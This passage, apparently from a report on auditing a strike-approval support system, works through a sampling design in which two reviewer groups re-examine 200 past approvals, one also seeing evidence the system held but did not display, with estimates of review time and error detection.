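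Suppose the outside body picks 200 past approvals at random. Auditors mix in some refused cases so that reviewers can't assume every file was approved. They also hide the earlier verdicts and the outcomes. Two groups review the same files, as in the display tests suggested earlier. One group sees each file exactly as the original approver did, and the other also sees the evidence that the system held but didn't show. Each reviewer has 10 minutes per file, so the 400 reviews of approved files take about 67 hours.

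If the first group refuses 10 of the 200 and the second refuses 40, the missing evidence mattered in about 15% of approvals, and the display needs to change. If both groups refuse 40, the evidence on the screen was probably sufficient and the original approvers didn't use it, perhaps because they were rushed.

That second conclusion is less certain, because reviewers who are not in combat may refuse more readily. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, since both work under the same conditions.

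If 1% of all approvals were badly wrong, a sample of 200 would also have about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewers might not recognise it, and some of their refusals would be mistakes. Auditors would therefore have to find out what was at each of the 40 sites, for example from later images or interviews with people who lived nearby.
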